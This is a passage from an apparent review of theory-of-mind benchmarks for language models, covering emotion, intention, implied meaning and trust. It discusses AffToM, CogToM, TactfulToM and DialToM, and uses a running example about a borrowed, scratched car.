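The right answer to "How does the husband think his wife feels?" therefore changes from "wronged" to "disbelieving and guilty". If he had not seen her find the second report, the answer would still be "wronged", whatever she actually felt. A model has to track what she believes, what he thinks she believes, and what he thinks she feels as a result.

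Hu and colleagues tested 22 existing models and one they had trained themselves. The table shows, for four of these models, the percentage of multiple-choice questions each got right. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Individual, video only | Multi-party, video only | Individual, with subtitles | Multi-party, with subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7 | 52.1 | 76.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.3 | 45.0 | 73.9 | 51.8 |
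| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.8 | 37.2 | 63.1 | 40.4 |
| AffToM-R1 (Qwen3.5-4B after training) | 65.5 | 50.6 | 66.4 | 52.7 |

GPT-5.5 was the best model overall but scored below 60% on the multi-party questions, even with subtitles. Five graduate students answered a sample of 250 questions between them and got 84.6% of the multi-party ones right.

Some of the questions come in pairs, one about the moment before an event and one about the moment after it. Models did better on the later question, and their most common mistake on the earlier one was to use information revealed only after the event. In one video, a man in a shop puts on a balaclava and picks up a cleaver, and a frightened woman sprays him. The question is what he believes she thinks of him before she uses the spray. According to the answer key, he assumes she sees him as an ordinary shopper. Qwen3.5-27B answered that he thinks she feels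 threatened, and cited the spraying as evidence. A model that predicts Nadia's annoyance before she has seen the scratch makes a similar mistake.

### What training changed

Hu and colleagues made AffToM-R1 by training Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, in two stages. In the first stage, the model learned from worked answers. For multi-party questions, these answers went from clues in the video to a character's mental state and then to a conclusion. In the second stage, they rewarded the model for giving correct answers in the right format, reasoning from the right character's viewpoint, describing mental states accurately and using evidence that supported its answer.

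Its score on the multi-party questions rose from 37.2% to 50.6%. A version trained only with the worked answers and the rewards for correctness and format reached 47.4%, so the rewards for good reasoning added about three of the roughly 13 percentage points gained.

Part of the gain may come from familiarity with this kind of question, since the same system generated the training and test questions. But the trained model also improved from 43.8% to 50.3% on Hi-ToM, a set of written stories about nested beliefs, and from 65.1% to 70.0% on Social-IQ 2.0, a separate video test. This suggests it learned something more general about following people's perspectives.

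### Why short stories give higher scores

Models do much better on the short written emotion items in CogToM than on AffToM. The two benchmarks differ in several ways, so the gap doesn't show that models understand emotions only in short written items.

Nesting probably accounts for much of the difficulty. On the same collection of videos, GPT-5.5 scored about 20 points lower on multi-party questions than on individual ones. The comparison is imperfect because the individual questions are often about something other than emotion, but the students also found the multi-party questions harder.

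Video also makes the task harder. The models received at most 64 still frames per video (about one every six seconds in a video of average length) and no audio, so they could easily miss a glance or a change in tone. Subtitles raised GPT-5.5's multi-party score by about five points and Qwen3.5-27B's by almost seven, so missing dialogue explains some but not most of the difficulty.

A short story also makes clear which facts matter. Gandhi and colleagues' story, for example, states which college Amy wants and which one accepts her. A six-minute drama shows many events and usually leaves the characters' goals unstated, so the model has to decide which events are relevant before it can work out how the characters appraise them.

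To make the test harder, Hu and colleagues favoured questions whose answers a language model could not guess without the video, and removed emotional words that might give the answer away. For instance, they would rewrite "react negatively" as "show a particular emotional reaction". Many written benchmarks do not filter their questions this way.

A tester would have to change one difference at a time to find out how much each matters. The tester could present Nadia's story as both a written paragraph and a video, and ask about each version how Nadia feels and how Omar thinks she feels. If a model did badly only on the second question, in both versions, nesting would be the likely cause. If it did badly on both questions but only in the video, it probably had trouble following the scene.

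### Who decides which emotion is correct

The benchmarks in this section take their correct answers from different sources. Yeo and Jaidka used a theory, and Gandhi and colleagues used the majority view of observers. For AffToM, AI agents generated the answers and human reviewers checked them. Sun and colleagues asked the people who felt the emotions.

Whether the answer key comes from the writer or from observers affects what a score means, because observers often misjudge other people's feelings. For half of the accounts in CAREBench, five observers each read the account and said what they thought the writer had felt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the writer, their choices averaged 0.62 for positive emotions and 0.56 for negative ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than the observers on positive emotions (0.49) and better on negative ones (0.64). If the answer key had come from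 the observers, a model could have lost points for understanding the writer better than they did.

A real person's own report is the best available standard for how they feel, though people can misread or misreport their feelings. In CAREBench, GPT-4o also helped the writers put their accounts together, which might make the stories easier for language models to interpret. For a fictional character like Nadia, the answer depends on what readers agree the story implies.

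In one AffToM scene, an imperial concubine tells the emperor through a closed door that she is unwell. According to the answer key, he believes her. Qwen3.5-27B answered that he thinks she is avoiding him out of guilt, and Hu and colleagues count this as reading too much into the scene. But the emperor asks her, "You don't want to see me again?", so he seems to suspect that she is avoiding him, and the model may have been wrong only about the guilt.

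Culture is another source of disagreement. In a different scene, a woman discusses a low-cost wedding with her boyfriend's relative and asks about the house and the betrothal gift, which the groom's family gives in Chinese custom. One wrong option says the relative thinks she sees the cheap wedding as disrespectful. How plausible that seems depends on what a viewer knows about such gifts. All participants in CAREBench came from the United States or the United Kingdom, so its results may not hold elsewhere.

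Tests can handle disagreement by scoring a model against the whole range of human answers. If 12 out of 20 readers say that Nadia is annoyed, six say hurt and two say not bothered, a model that gives all its weight to "annoyed" misses the answers of 40% of readers. Models seem to have trouble predicting disagreement. In CAREBench, the models tested on this were poor at identifying which appraisals people would disagree about, and telling them about an observer's background and personality helped little.

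Testers can also ask how an emotion changes. Readers who can't agree on whether Nadia is annoyed or hurt will mostly agree that she feels worse after seeing the scratch, and that she would be less angry with Omar if she thought a cyclist had done it. Sun and colleagues tried something similar by replacing the writer's explanation of an event with an observer's contrasting one. The emotions that Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 predicted generally shifted in the same direction as the human ratings. Llama 3.1 and PsyLLM responded more weakly, although they had been reasonably good at naming negative emotions in the original stories. Asking about changes can therefore reveal a weakness that asking for a single emotion label would miss.

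## Intentions and implied meaning

How annoyed Nadia is with Omar will depend partly on why she thinks he left her car in the side street. He might have been hiding the damage or just taking the only free space, and she can't tell which from where the car is parked.

### Wanting, intending and foreseeing

In the belief–desire–intention model, an intention differs from a desire in that it involves commitment. Michael Bratman argued that an intention, unlike even a strong desire, settles what a person will do and shapes their other plans. For example, someone can want to catch the nine o'clock train and also want to go to a breakfast at half past eight. Once they intend to catch the train, they stop debating whether to go, work out how to reach the station, and turn down the breakfast.

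In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned this idea into a formal definition, from which Ma and colleagues take the phrase "choice with commitment". The definition centers on persistence, meaning roughly that a person keeps an intended goal until they believe that they have achieved it or that they can't.

Three cases show how intending differs from wanting and from foreseeing:

- **Wanting without intending:** Omar would love to keep the car for the weekend, but he has promised to return it by six and never considers breaking his promise.
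- **Intending without wanting:** Omar decides to tell Nadia about the scratch that evening, although he dreads the conversation. He may want a clear conscience, but he doesn't want the conversation itself.
- **Foreseeing without intending:** Omar knows that Nadia will have to walk further to reach the side street. If she happened to be passing and didn't have to walk at all, he would still have done everything he set out to do.

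People's judgements about whether a foreseen side effect was intentional depend on whether the effect is good or bad. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring how it affects the environment. Most people said that he harmed the environment intentionally if he knew the programme would harm it, but not that he helped it intentionally if he knew it would help. A test question about whether someone acted "intentionally" may therefore measure judgements of blame. It is safer to ask what the person was trying to achieve.

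### Why Omar chose the side street

We can tell Omar's possible intentions apart by what he persists in doing. If he is hiding the scratch, he won't move the car when a space opens outside Nadia's house, and he will look for another place out of sight if the side street is full. If he only needs a space, he will be willing to park under her window.

The original story includes no such detail. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) proposes testing inferences about intentions in two stages. A model first suggests intentions that could explain the behaviour, then reasons about which of them the evidence supports. In Omar's case, a model that answers well would suggest both hiding the scratch and finding a space as possible intentions, then say that the story doesn't give enough evidence to choose between them.

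The two explanations can also mix. Omar might take the only free space and be glad that it is out of sight. He would then want and expect the scratch to stay hidden, without having parked there for that reason. His failure to tell Nadia is a separate act, and convenience is a much weaker explanation for it.

### Intending to be understood

Ma and colleagues distinguish intentions to act from intentions to communicate. Of the 21 benchmarks they reviewed, ten test intentions to act and only four test intentions to communicate.

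The philosopher Paul Grice treated communication as a kind of purposeful action that differs from others because speakers want their audience to recognise what they are trying to do. If Omar is hiding the scratch, he succeeds only if Nadia does not recognise his intention, but when she writes, "Thanks for taking such good care of it", she succeeds only if he recognises hers. If he thinks she is really thanking him, he has understood her words but not what she meant by them.

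A question about communicative intention has to ask what the speaker wants the listener to understand. In one CogToM example, a student buys a half-price roast chicken during an outbreak of bird flu, and the woman behind him in the queue asks whether he has heard any news recently. The correct answer is that she is warning him about the chicken. One wrong option, based on a literal reading of her question, is that she is making conversation.

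### Whether non-literal communication belongs on the list

The ATOMS category of non-literal communication covers irony, selfish lies, white lies, false statements made by mistake, humour and faux pas. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) quotes a definition of a faux pas as a remark made without considering that the listener might not want to hear it. A faux pas isn't a mental state, but it is on the list because ATOMS sorts tests that psychologists had used with children. The category's name is also somewhat imprecise, since people who lie or commit a faux pas usually mean their words literally.

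The table shows how the speaker's beliefs and intentions distinguish five remarks about the car.

| Remark | Kind | Does the speaker believe it? | Does the speaker want the listener to believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia to Omar: "Thanks for taking such good care of it." | Irony | No, she thinks he was careless | No, she wants him to see that she is annoyed |
| Nadia, after Omar apologises: "I'd never have noticed." | White lie | No | Yes, to spare his feelings |
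| Omar: "It was like that when I collected it." | Selfish lie | No | Yes, to avoid blame |
| Nadia to a friend, before she sees the scratch: "He brought it back without a mark." | Mistake | Yes | Yes |
| A neighbour to Nadia, before she sees the scratch: "Shame about the door." | Faux pas | Yes | He assumes that she already knows |

The main argument for removing the category is that a test that already covers beliefs, knowledge, emotions and communicative intentions covers everything in the table. The boundaries are also arbitrary. Tong and colleagues classify a task about a mother's remark that her son's room is "like a pigsty" under intention, but classify sarcasm under non-literal communication, although both tasks ask why someone said something that isn't literally true. A model may also recognise sarcasm just because warm thanks follow bad news, without working out what the speaker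 thinks.

The argument for keeping implied meaning as a category is that a model may answer each of the simpler questions correctly and still fail to combine the answers. An assistant needs to combine them when someone asks how to reply to Nadia's message. Benchmark designers have mostly kept the category. For example, *CoMMET* (2026), which uses pictures as well as text, covers all seven ATOMS categories and adds moral reasoning.

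### How testers ask about intentions

ToMBench's intention category tests four abilities: completing a failed action, recognising that different intentions can lie behind the same act or result, predicting what someone will do next, and explaining why they did something. On the English version, GPT-4 scored 84.7% on intention, its best category. On the Chinese version, it scored 77.8%, compared with 90.4% for the students whom Chen, Wu and colleagues recruited.

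CogToM divides intention into seven tasks. One adapts an experiment in which 18-month-old children watched an adult try and fail to do something, then did what the adult had intended. In the written version, Kazuha swings a sword at some bamboo, misses and scratches a passing cat. The model has to choose an action that would achieve his goal, and the correct answer is to cut the bamboo with an axe. Two of the wrong options repeat parts of the scene without serving that goal, such as performing a sword dance in the courtyard.

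The action-prediction task, on which the two students agreed least, has the same problem as the side street example. In its example, Zhiwei and Xiaolan are planning a trip while Mingda, who isn't invited, listens. Zhiwei notices him and glances at Xiaolan, who shakes her head and goes back to the travel guide. According to the answer key, Zhiwei will suggest moving somewhere else. But one of the options marked wrong, that he ignores Mingda and carries on planning, seems just as likely.

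Tong and colleagues single out the harmful-intention task as one on which models did much worse than on others in the category, although the students agreed on 93% of its questions. In the example, a doctor asks Xiao Wang to add a fluid to a patient's drip. The options vary what the label says and what the bottle contains:

| | Harmless fluid, patient stable | Insulin overdose, patient harmed |
|---|---|---|
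| **Label says "regular supplement"** | Intention and outcome both harmless | Harmless intention, harmful outcome |
| **Label warns of a fatal overdose** | Harmful intention, harmless outcome | Intention and outcome both harmful |

The model has to pick a situation where the intention and the outcome differ in harmfulness, and then one where they match. This is a good way to stop it from inferring the intention from the outcome. But low scores could have at least two other explanations.

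The first is the amount of comparison involved. To answer one question, a model has to judge the intention and the outcome in several situations and compare them without reasoning in writing, which CogToM doesn't allow. A model could understand each situation and still lose track of the comparison.

The answer key also treats foreseeing harm as intending it. According to the key, Xiao Wang wanted the patient to get worse when he used the bottle with the warning label. But the doctor told him to add the fluid, so he may have been following an order that he should have refused. If so, he would still deserve blame, but the patient's death would not be his aim. A clearer item would give him a motive, such as a grudge against the patient. It would also cover one situation at a time, asking what he expected to happen and what he was trying to do.

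### White lies and faux pas

*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on whether models can combine the parts of an implied meaning. The researchers wrote 100 short outlines of white lies and used GPT-4o to help expand them into conversations. Each lie involves a truth, a false statement and a reason for making that statement. For example, someone who wants to turn down an invitation without hurting a friend says they have a reservation that night. Characters leave and rejoin the conversation, so some know the truth while others hear only the lie.

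Liu and colleagues tested whether models understand lies by asking whether a statement in a conversation was true and why the person made it. None of the nine models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, got both questions right half of the time. People scored above 85% on every type of question, though only 12 people took part and they answered questions on a sample of the conversations.

The results for DeepSeek-V3, one of the best of these models, depended on how much the conversation gave away:

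| What the conversation reveals | Recognised that the statement was false | Chose the right motive |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that contradicts the lie | 79.4% | 88.2% |
| A fact that casts doubt on it | 51.9% | 66.7% |
| Neither | 34.8% | 65.2% |

In the last row, the model must have chosen the right motive in at least 30% of the conversations without recognising that the statement was a lie. The percentages are rough, since they fit 8 and 15 out of 23 conversations. The answer options probably helped the model, because when DeepSeek-V3 had to give the motive in its own words, its accuracy across all three kinds of conversation fell from 75% to between 26% and 36%, depending on the scoring method. The last row may also underrate the model, because a person who wants to turn down an invitation politely might really have a reservation.

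Faux pas tests show a different gap between the parts. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) uses a story in which Helen's husband is planning a surprise party for her. Sarah spills coffee on a new dress and tells Helen, "I was going to wear this to your party!" The first questions are whether anyone said something awkward, who said it and why it was awkward. The next are why Sarah said it, whether she remembered that the party was a surprise, and how Helen felt. GPT-4 came close to human accuracy on this test in late 2023.

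Holl-Etten and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 study by James Strachan and colleagues, in which GPT-4 scored about 60% on a children's version and people about 90%. That study's main score came from a single question about whether the speaker knew or remembered the fact that made the remark awkward. GPT-4 often recognised that the remark could offend but failed to work out whether the speaker knew that fact. The two studies used different stories and prompts, so the choice of question may not explain the whole difference in scores. Still, an overall score would hide cases where a model notices that a remark is awkward but doesn't work out what the speaker knew.

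Tests should therefore include white lies and faux pas, but not classify them as mental states. A tester could ask what Nadia believes about the car, what she wants Omar to understand and what her message means. The last answer would show whether the model can combine her belief and her intention to interpret the message.

### Do belief and implied meaning share components?

If understanding an implied meaning largely consists of working out beliefs and intentions, a language model might use the same internal components for both. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked for such components. They compared theory-of-mind tests, many of them about beliefs, with tests of pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out from context what a speaker means.

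Across 48 models, scores on the two kinds of test had a correlation of 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did, after allowing for each model's size and type of training. To find out whether the same components were responsible, Tsvilodub and colleagues then experimented on 20 of the models:

1. They gave each model stories that require theory of mind, such as one about a man whose keys someone has moved, and stories that don't, such as one about an out-of-date bus timetable.
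2. They identified the units inside the model whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of all units.
3. They switched those units off and tested the model again.
4. For comparison, they switched off the same number of units whose activity had differed least.

They repeated this with several sets of stories. The table shows how much performance fell, on the scale of their statistical model, where 0 means no change. The "extra" columns show how much more it fell than when they switched off the comparison units.

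| Stories used to find the units | Fall in theory of mind | Extra | Fall in pragmatics | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all methods | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Economic games | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| False beliefs and desires | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Irony and deceit | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.23 | −0.05 |

On average, switching off the theory-of-mind units damaged both skills more than switching off the comparison units, which suggests that the skills share some components. But switching off the comparison units also caused most of the same average fall. The evidence comes mainly from the stories about games and about false beliefs and desires.

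The units identified using stories about irony and deceit should have mattered most for pragmatics, but switching them off did no more damage than switching off the comparison units. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling. One possible reason is that the model had to label a remark in these stories as literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless, so the units may be involved in choosing a label.

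The components shared by theory of mind and pragmatics may not be specific to reasoning about minds. Switching off the theory-of-mind units did not reliably reduce scores on general language tests, but the drop in pragmatics scores was not reliably larger than the drop on those tests. It also reduced performance on a task that involves tracking which object is in which box, so theory of mind and pragmatics may both depend partly on a more general ability to track where things are.

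These results don't justify combining the two scores. A correlation of 0.68 means that one score accounts for a little under half of the variation in the other (0.68² ≈ 0.46). The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so part of the correlation probably reflects larger models doing better at most things. Two models that reason about beliefs equally well could still differ in how well they understand irony.

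But a tester shouldn't count high scores on both as independent evidence for theory of mind, because the same general ability could have produced them. A reality check like the one in the grid-world pilot, such as asking which door has the scratch, would help show whether mistakes about Nadia's beliefs and her message both come from losing track of the story.

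## Trust

Omar knows from Nadia's message that she is annoyed, but people often keep lending things to friends who annoy them. Whether she lends him the car again depends largely on whether she still trusts him.

Trust is an attitude in which one person (the trustor) accepts being vulnerable to another (the trustee), usually about some matter. When Nadia handed Omar the keys to her car, she made herself vulnerable because he could then damage the car, bring it back late, or lie to her about either.

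### Trust and reliance

Suppose a second owner, Ruth, also lends Omar a car until six. She barely knows him and lends it only because she holds a £500 deposit. Both owners want their cars back undamaged, expect to get them back, and hand over the keys, but differences between them appear when something changes.

| | Nadia, who trusts Omar | Ruth, who holds his deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Why she expects the car back | He promised, and he cares how she feels | He wants his £500 |
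| If he keeps the car overnight | She feels let down or even betrayed | She is annoyed and keeps the money |
| If he asks again but has no money | She lends it as before | She refuses |

Most philosophers would say that Ruth relies on Omar without trusting him. People also rely on chairs and the weather, but they don't think a chair has betrayed them when it breaks. According to *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by the fact that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed.

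Philosophers disagree about what makes betrayal possible. Baier thought that a trustor relies on the other person's goodwill rather than on their fear, habit or self-interest. Katherine Hawley thought that a commitment makes betrayal possible. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Hawley's example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch, so someone else eats the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague but has no right to feel betrayed on a day without leftovers. If the two have agreed to eat together, the reliance starts to look like trust.

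On a third group of views, Ruth does trust Omar. These views define trusting someone as judging that relying on them carries little risk because it is in their interest to do as expected. The usual counterexample is a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears being sued. His employees can predict how he will behave, but few people would call him trustworthy.

Precautions don't always rule out trust. If Nadia secretly followed Omar all afternoon to check on his driving, it would be odd to say she trusted him to drive carefully. But parents who buy extra insurance before a teenager borrows the car may still trust the teenager. This may be because insurance protects the parents without giving the teenager a new motive to be careful, whereas a deposit works by giving Omar such a motive.

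Asking whether Nadia would lend Omar something else does not quite test for trust, because Ruth would also lend him something else if he left another deposit.

### Three accounts of what trust is

Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman developed their account of trust in 1995 for people who work together. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) summarises trust in this account as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, based on expectations about what they will do. Those expectations rest on the trustee's ability, benevolence (whether they act in the trustor's interest) and integrity (whether they are honest and keep to their principles). Scratching the car counts against Omar's ability as a driver, and hiding the scratch counts against his integrity.

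Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone treat trust as a compound of beliefs and goals. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025) lists its four parts as a trustor, a trustee, an action and a goal. For example, Nadia wants her car back undamaged by six. She trusts Omar if she believes he is able and willing to do what will achieve that goal.

For Baier and for Karen Jones, trust also involves feeling. In a 1996 paper, Jones described it as optimism about the other person's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that the thought of someone counting on them will move them to act. Jones explained this optimism in terms of feelings and not beliefs, although it often leads to beliefs. (Jones later accepted that some cases of trust involve no optimism.)

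These accounts suggest different test questions:

| Account | Question about Nadia |
|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | Is she willing to let Omar take her car where she can't check on him? |
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | Does she think he is able and willing to bring it back undamaged by six? |
| Baier and Jones | Does she feel confident that he will take care of it because she is counting on him? |

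The answers can differ. Some parents lend the family car to a teenager they suspect will misuse it, hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. These parents would answer yes to the first question and no to the other two.

Trust also depends on what someone is being trusted to do. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone trusts a neighbour to water a plant but not to look after a daughter. Most philosophers treat this three-part form, in which A trusts B to do X, as basic. Paul Faulkner disagrees, because an infant trusts its mother without having a particular task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love, which nobody explains as loving a person for some specific purpose. These philosophers may be right about infants and close relationships. But in a story about a borrowed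 car, the answer to "Does Nadia trust Omar?" may depend on whether the question is about his driving or his honesty.

### Does trust reduce to beliefs and desires?

If Castelfranchi and Falcone are right, a test might not need trust questions at all. The argument goes like this:

1. Nadia's trust in Omar consists of wanting him to look after the car and believing that he can and will.
2. Questions about beliefs and desires already cover that want and those beliefs.
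3. So a model that answers those questions correctly has worked out whether she trusts him.

Ruth is a problem for the first premise because she has the desire and the beliefs but doesn't trust Omar. A defender can repair the premise by adding a belief about Omar's reasons, such as the belief that he will return the car out of goodwill. Similarly, on Hawley's account, trusting someone means believing that they have a commitment and relying on them to meet it, while distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. But reliance isn't a belief, so even the repaired version needs more than beliefs and desires.

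Therapeutic trust raises the opposite problem, because the parents seem to trust the teenager without having the belief. The defender can reply that they are only acting as if they did. That description is reasonable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats the case as unusual, so I would not give it much weight.

A stronger objection is that trust affects how people interpret evidence. Jones pointed out that people who trust someone draw some conclusions about that person and not others. If Nadia trusts Omar, she will probably assume that he used the side street because it had the only free space.

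But a strong belief can have the same effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a borrower with nothing to hide parks in the side street 20% of the time and one with something to hide does so 80% of the time. Nadia starts out 95% sure that Omar is hiding nothing, and Ruth starts out 60% sure. After they learn where he parked, Bayes's rule gives:

Nadia: (0.95 × 0.2) ÷ (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 83%

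Ruth: (0.60 × 0.2) ÷ (0.60 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.8) ≈ 27%

Nadia and Ruth both reasoned correctly from the same fact, but only Nadia still thinks well of him. A favourable interpretation counts against the first premise only when it goes further than the trustor's earlier beliefs justify, as when someone stands by a friend despite clear evidence of guilt. Even then it may not count against the premise, because people sometimes hold ordinary beliefs despite the evidence too.

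The second premise is true of an ideal test but not of most existing ones. Belief questions are usually about where a character thinks an object is or what she thinks has happened, and rarely about what she thinks of another character's skill, honesty or motives. A test without trust questions will therefore probably miss the beliefs that trust depends on.

The third step is the weakest. As with emotion, a model can get the parts right and still combine them wrongly. Nadia may be 90% sure that Omar drives well and 60% sure that he would admit to an accident. Whether she lends him her car also depends on what it is worth to her and how readily she trusts people, so another owner with the same beliefs might refuse. The reduction may roughly describe what trust is made of, but it doesn't show that trust questions are redundant.

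### How DialToM tests trust

DialToM, the only benchmark in the earlier comparison that covers trust, uses real conversations between two people. They come from three existing collections:

- **Counselling:** 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor helps a client think through a change such as drinking less.
- **Emotional support:** 1,300 conversations between a supporter and someone with a problem, such as a breakup.
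- **Persuasion:** 1,017 conversations in which one person tries to get another to give part of a small payment to charity.

Yadav and colleagues cut these into 5,943 excerpts of roughly 200 words. For each excerpt they wanted six questions about the client, support seeker or persuadee, one each on belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge and trust. They prompted GPT-4o to write the answer options by taking that person's role and answering a question such as "Do you trust the counselor?" four times, first as accurately as possible and then with three wrong but confusing answers. Each trust answer had to begin with words like "I view the counselor as".

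Twenty-two paid verifiers then checked a sample of 1,200 questions, and Yadav and colleagues kept the 999 that passed. (A separate task asks models to predict how a conversation continues.)

Yadav and colleagues argue that trust should be included because the other five attributes don't capture how a relationship develops. Trust builds up over a conversation, and both counselling and persuasion depend on it. This is a good argument that trust matters in such conversations, but it doesn't show that trust differs from belief. The answer format makes the two hard to separate, because "I view the counselor as trustworthy" expresses a belief about the counsellor. That answer doesn't indicate what the client would tell the counsellor, or how the client would feel if the counsellor repeated it to someone else.

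### Scores on trust

Fourteen models read the excerpts and chose among the four options. The table shows the results for eight of them.

| Model | Trust | Range for the other five attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 97.7–100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.7% | 95.5–99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 94.8–99.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 88.0% | 97.7–99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 84.2% | 95.4–98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1% | 96.1–99.4% |
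| Mistral 24B | 68.9% | 54.9–78.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 48.1% | 37.1–63.6% |

Nine of the fourteen models had their lowest score on trust. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and the two Mistral models, both of which scored lowest on emotion.

Yadav and colleagues do not give the number of trust questions, but the percentages nearly determine it. GPT-5's 84.15% is 154 out of 183, GPT-4.1's 78.14% is 143 out of 183, and DeepSeek V3's 96.72% is 177 out of 183. The same method gives 174 questions on belief, 158 on desire, 154 on intention, 175 on emotion and 155 on knowledge. Together with the 183 on trust, these add up to 999.

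The test has enough trust questions to rule out chance as the explanation for GPT-5's low trust score. GPT-5 got 29 of the 183 trust questions wrong, compared with 24 of the 816 others. The margin of error on its trust score is about five percentage points either way, and that score is eleven points below its next-lowest score.

The source of GPT-5's difficulty is less clear. Mayer and colleagues' account has three factors, but Yadav and colleagues merged them into one, the strength of the rapport between the speakers. They also set no scale, and acknowledge that some answers are all-or-nothing ("trustworthy") while others are matters of degree ("moderately trustworthy"). If a client thanks the counsellor warmly but avoids one subject, and the options include both descriptions, a model that picks the wrong one may have understood the client but used a different threshold for "trustworthy".

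The high scores of Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3 suggest that the trust questions are not too ambiguous to answer reliably. If they were, no model could agree with the answer key 97% of the time unless it happened to judge borderline cases as GPT-4o did. A shared writing style doesn't obviously explain the high scores, since GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as GPT-4o and did much worse. DeepSeek V3 answered without reasoning at length, so a model doesn't need long reasoning to score well.

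A model may also be able to score well just by choosing the most favourable description. In all three complete mental-state profiles that Yadav and colleagues print, the person trusts the other speaker, and this shortcut could work if most of the correct answers are like that. A tester could check for it by showing models the options without the conversation.

The conversations also limit what the scores can show about trust. The participants in the persuasion conversations were strangers deciding what to do with a couple of dollars, so they had little to lose. One profile describes the persuader as trustworthy for explaining the charity's work clearly, but does not specify what the persuadee trusts the persuader to do. The questions also cover trust in only one direction, so none covers whether a counsellor trusts a client to tell the truth.

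### The lay participants

Yadav and colleagues also had ordinary crowd workers answer 900 of the attribution questions, three to a question. The workers scored 32.3% on counselling, 24.3% on emotional support and 24.0% on persuasion, compared with 25% expected from guessing. These scores combine all six attributes, so they don't show how well people did on trust.

The verifiers, by contrast, agreed closely, scoring between 0.88 and 0.92 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But their task was easier, because they checked whether the option marked as correct was the best one, while the lay participants had to choose from four options without seeing the key.

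That difference can hardly explain scores as low as guessing would produce. Yadav and colleagues found that when two or three people missed a question, they nearly always chose the same wrong option. They conclude that the wrong options were tempting, as intended, and that the questions are hard for people without training.

A mix-up in the order of the options, so that the program compared people's choices with the wrong letters, would explain the numbers at least as well. At least two of the three people who answered each question were wrong on 657 of the 900 questions. They gave 1,897 wrong answers on those 657, so all three must have been wrong on 583. These people agreed with each other on most questions but matched the key about as often as random letters would.

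The questions are also less likely to be hard because, according to Yadav and colleagues, workers had to score at least 80% on a version of the same task before taking part. The sample questions look easy too. In one, the person being persuaded agrees to give half of $2 to charity, and the correct answer about their intention is "I will donate $1 to Save The Children."

None of this proves there was a mix-up, but until someone checks, the lay scores are poor evidence that models understand trust better than people do, or that people find these questions hard. To check, a tester could have a new group of readers answer the 183 trust questions and compare their answers with the key and with GPT-5's 29 mistakes.

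### Other tests of trust

DialToM is not the only attempt to study trust in language models, but most of the others test something different.

The closest to a test of trust is the 2025 pilot by Debnath and colleagues. They wrote five conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student, who at first makes progress, then misses a second deadline without having asked for help, and finally leaves for a job in industry. After each conversation, a model had to say what each person's goal was, how much trust there was between them, and how the person being trusted could earn more of it.

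This design improves on DialToM by following one relationship through several events and by using separate questions about willingness, competence and safety (whether each person feels secure with the other). After the missed deadline, for example, the professor doubts Alex's competence but is still willing to help him.

The scoring is much weaker. The first author wrote a reference answer for each part, and the researchers scored four models' answers from 0 to 3 by how well they matched it. For the level of trust after the missed deadline, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 9B scored 3 and Mixtral 8x7B scored 1. Because the standard is one person's judgement, it is hard to say what a 2 or a 3 means. Some of the answers would also fit almost any story, such as the reference answer for the first meeting, which is that there is a foundation of trust with room to grow.

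Debnath and colleagues noticed another problem, in their own question about how the trustee could earn more trust. The question didn't specify which person was the trustee, so some models answered for one direction of trust and others for both.

#### Trust as a graph

In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) represent trust as a network of points joined by numbered links, the kind of network used to detect fraud among anonymous Bitcoin traders. They generated small artificial networks and wrote questions with answers fixed by rules. Under one rule, trust along a chain equals the lowest level in the chain, so if Nadia trusts Omar at level 4 and Omar trusts his cousin at level 2, Nadia trusts the cousin at level 2.

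The best combinations of model and prompt scored at least 97% on each of the five tasks, but the prompt made a large difference. On the chain task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 5% with a plain question, below the 20% expected from guessing, and 100% when the prompt included principles from research on trust. This suggests that the model could apply the rule but did not use it without such prompting.

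Most people would not assume it either. Nadia may trust Omar completely and have no opinion of his cousin. Similarly, the correct level of trust in a new context is always 0 in the task on context, but someone who trusts Omar with her car has some reason to trust him with her bicycle. These rules may be sensible in computer security. A high score shows that a model can reason about a graph, but a theory-of-mind test would be about the subjective side of trust, which Wang, Sun and colleagues deliberately left out.

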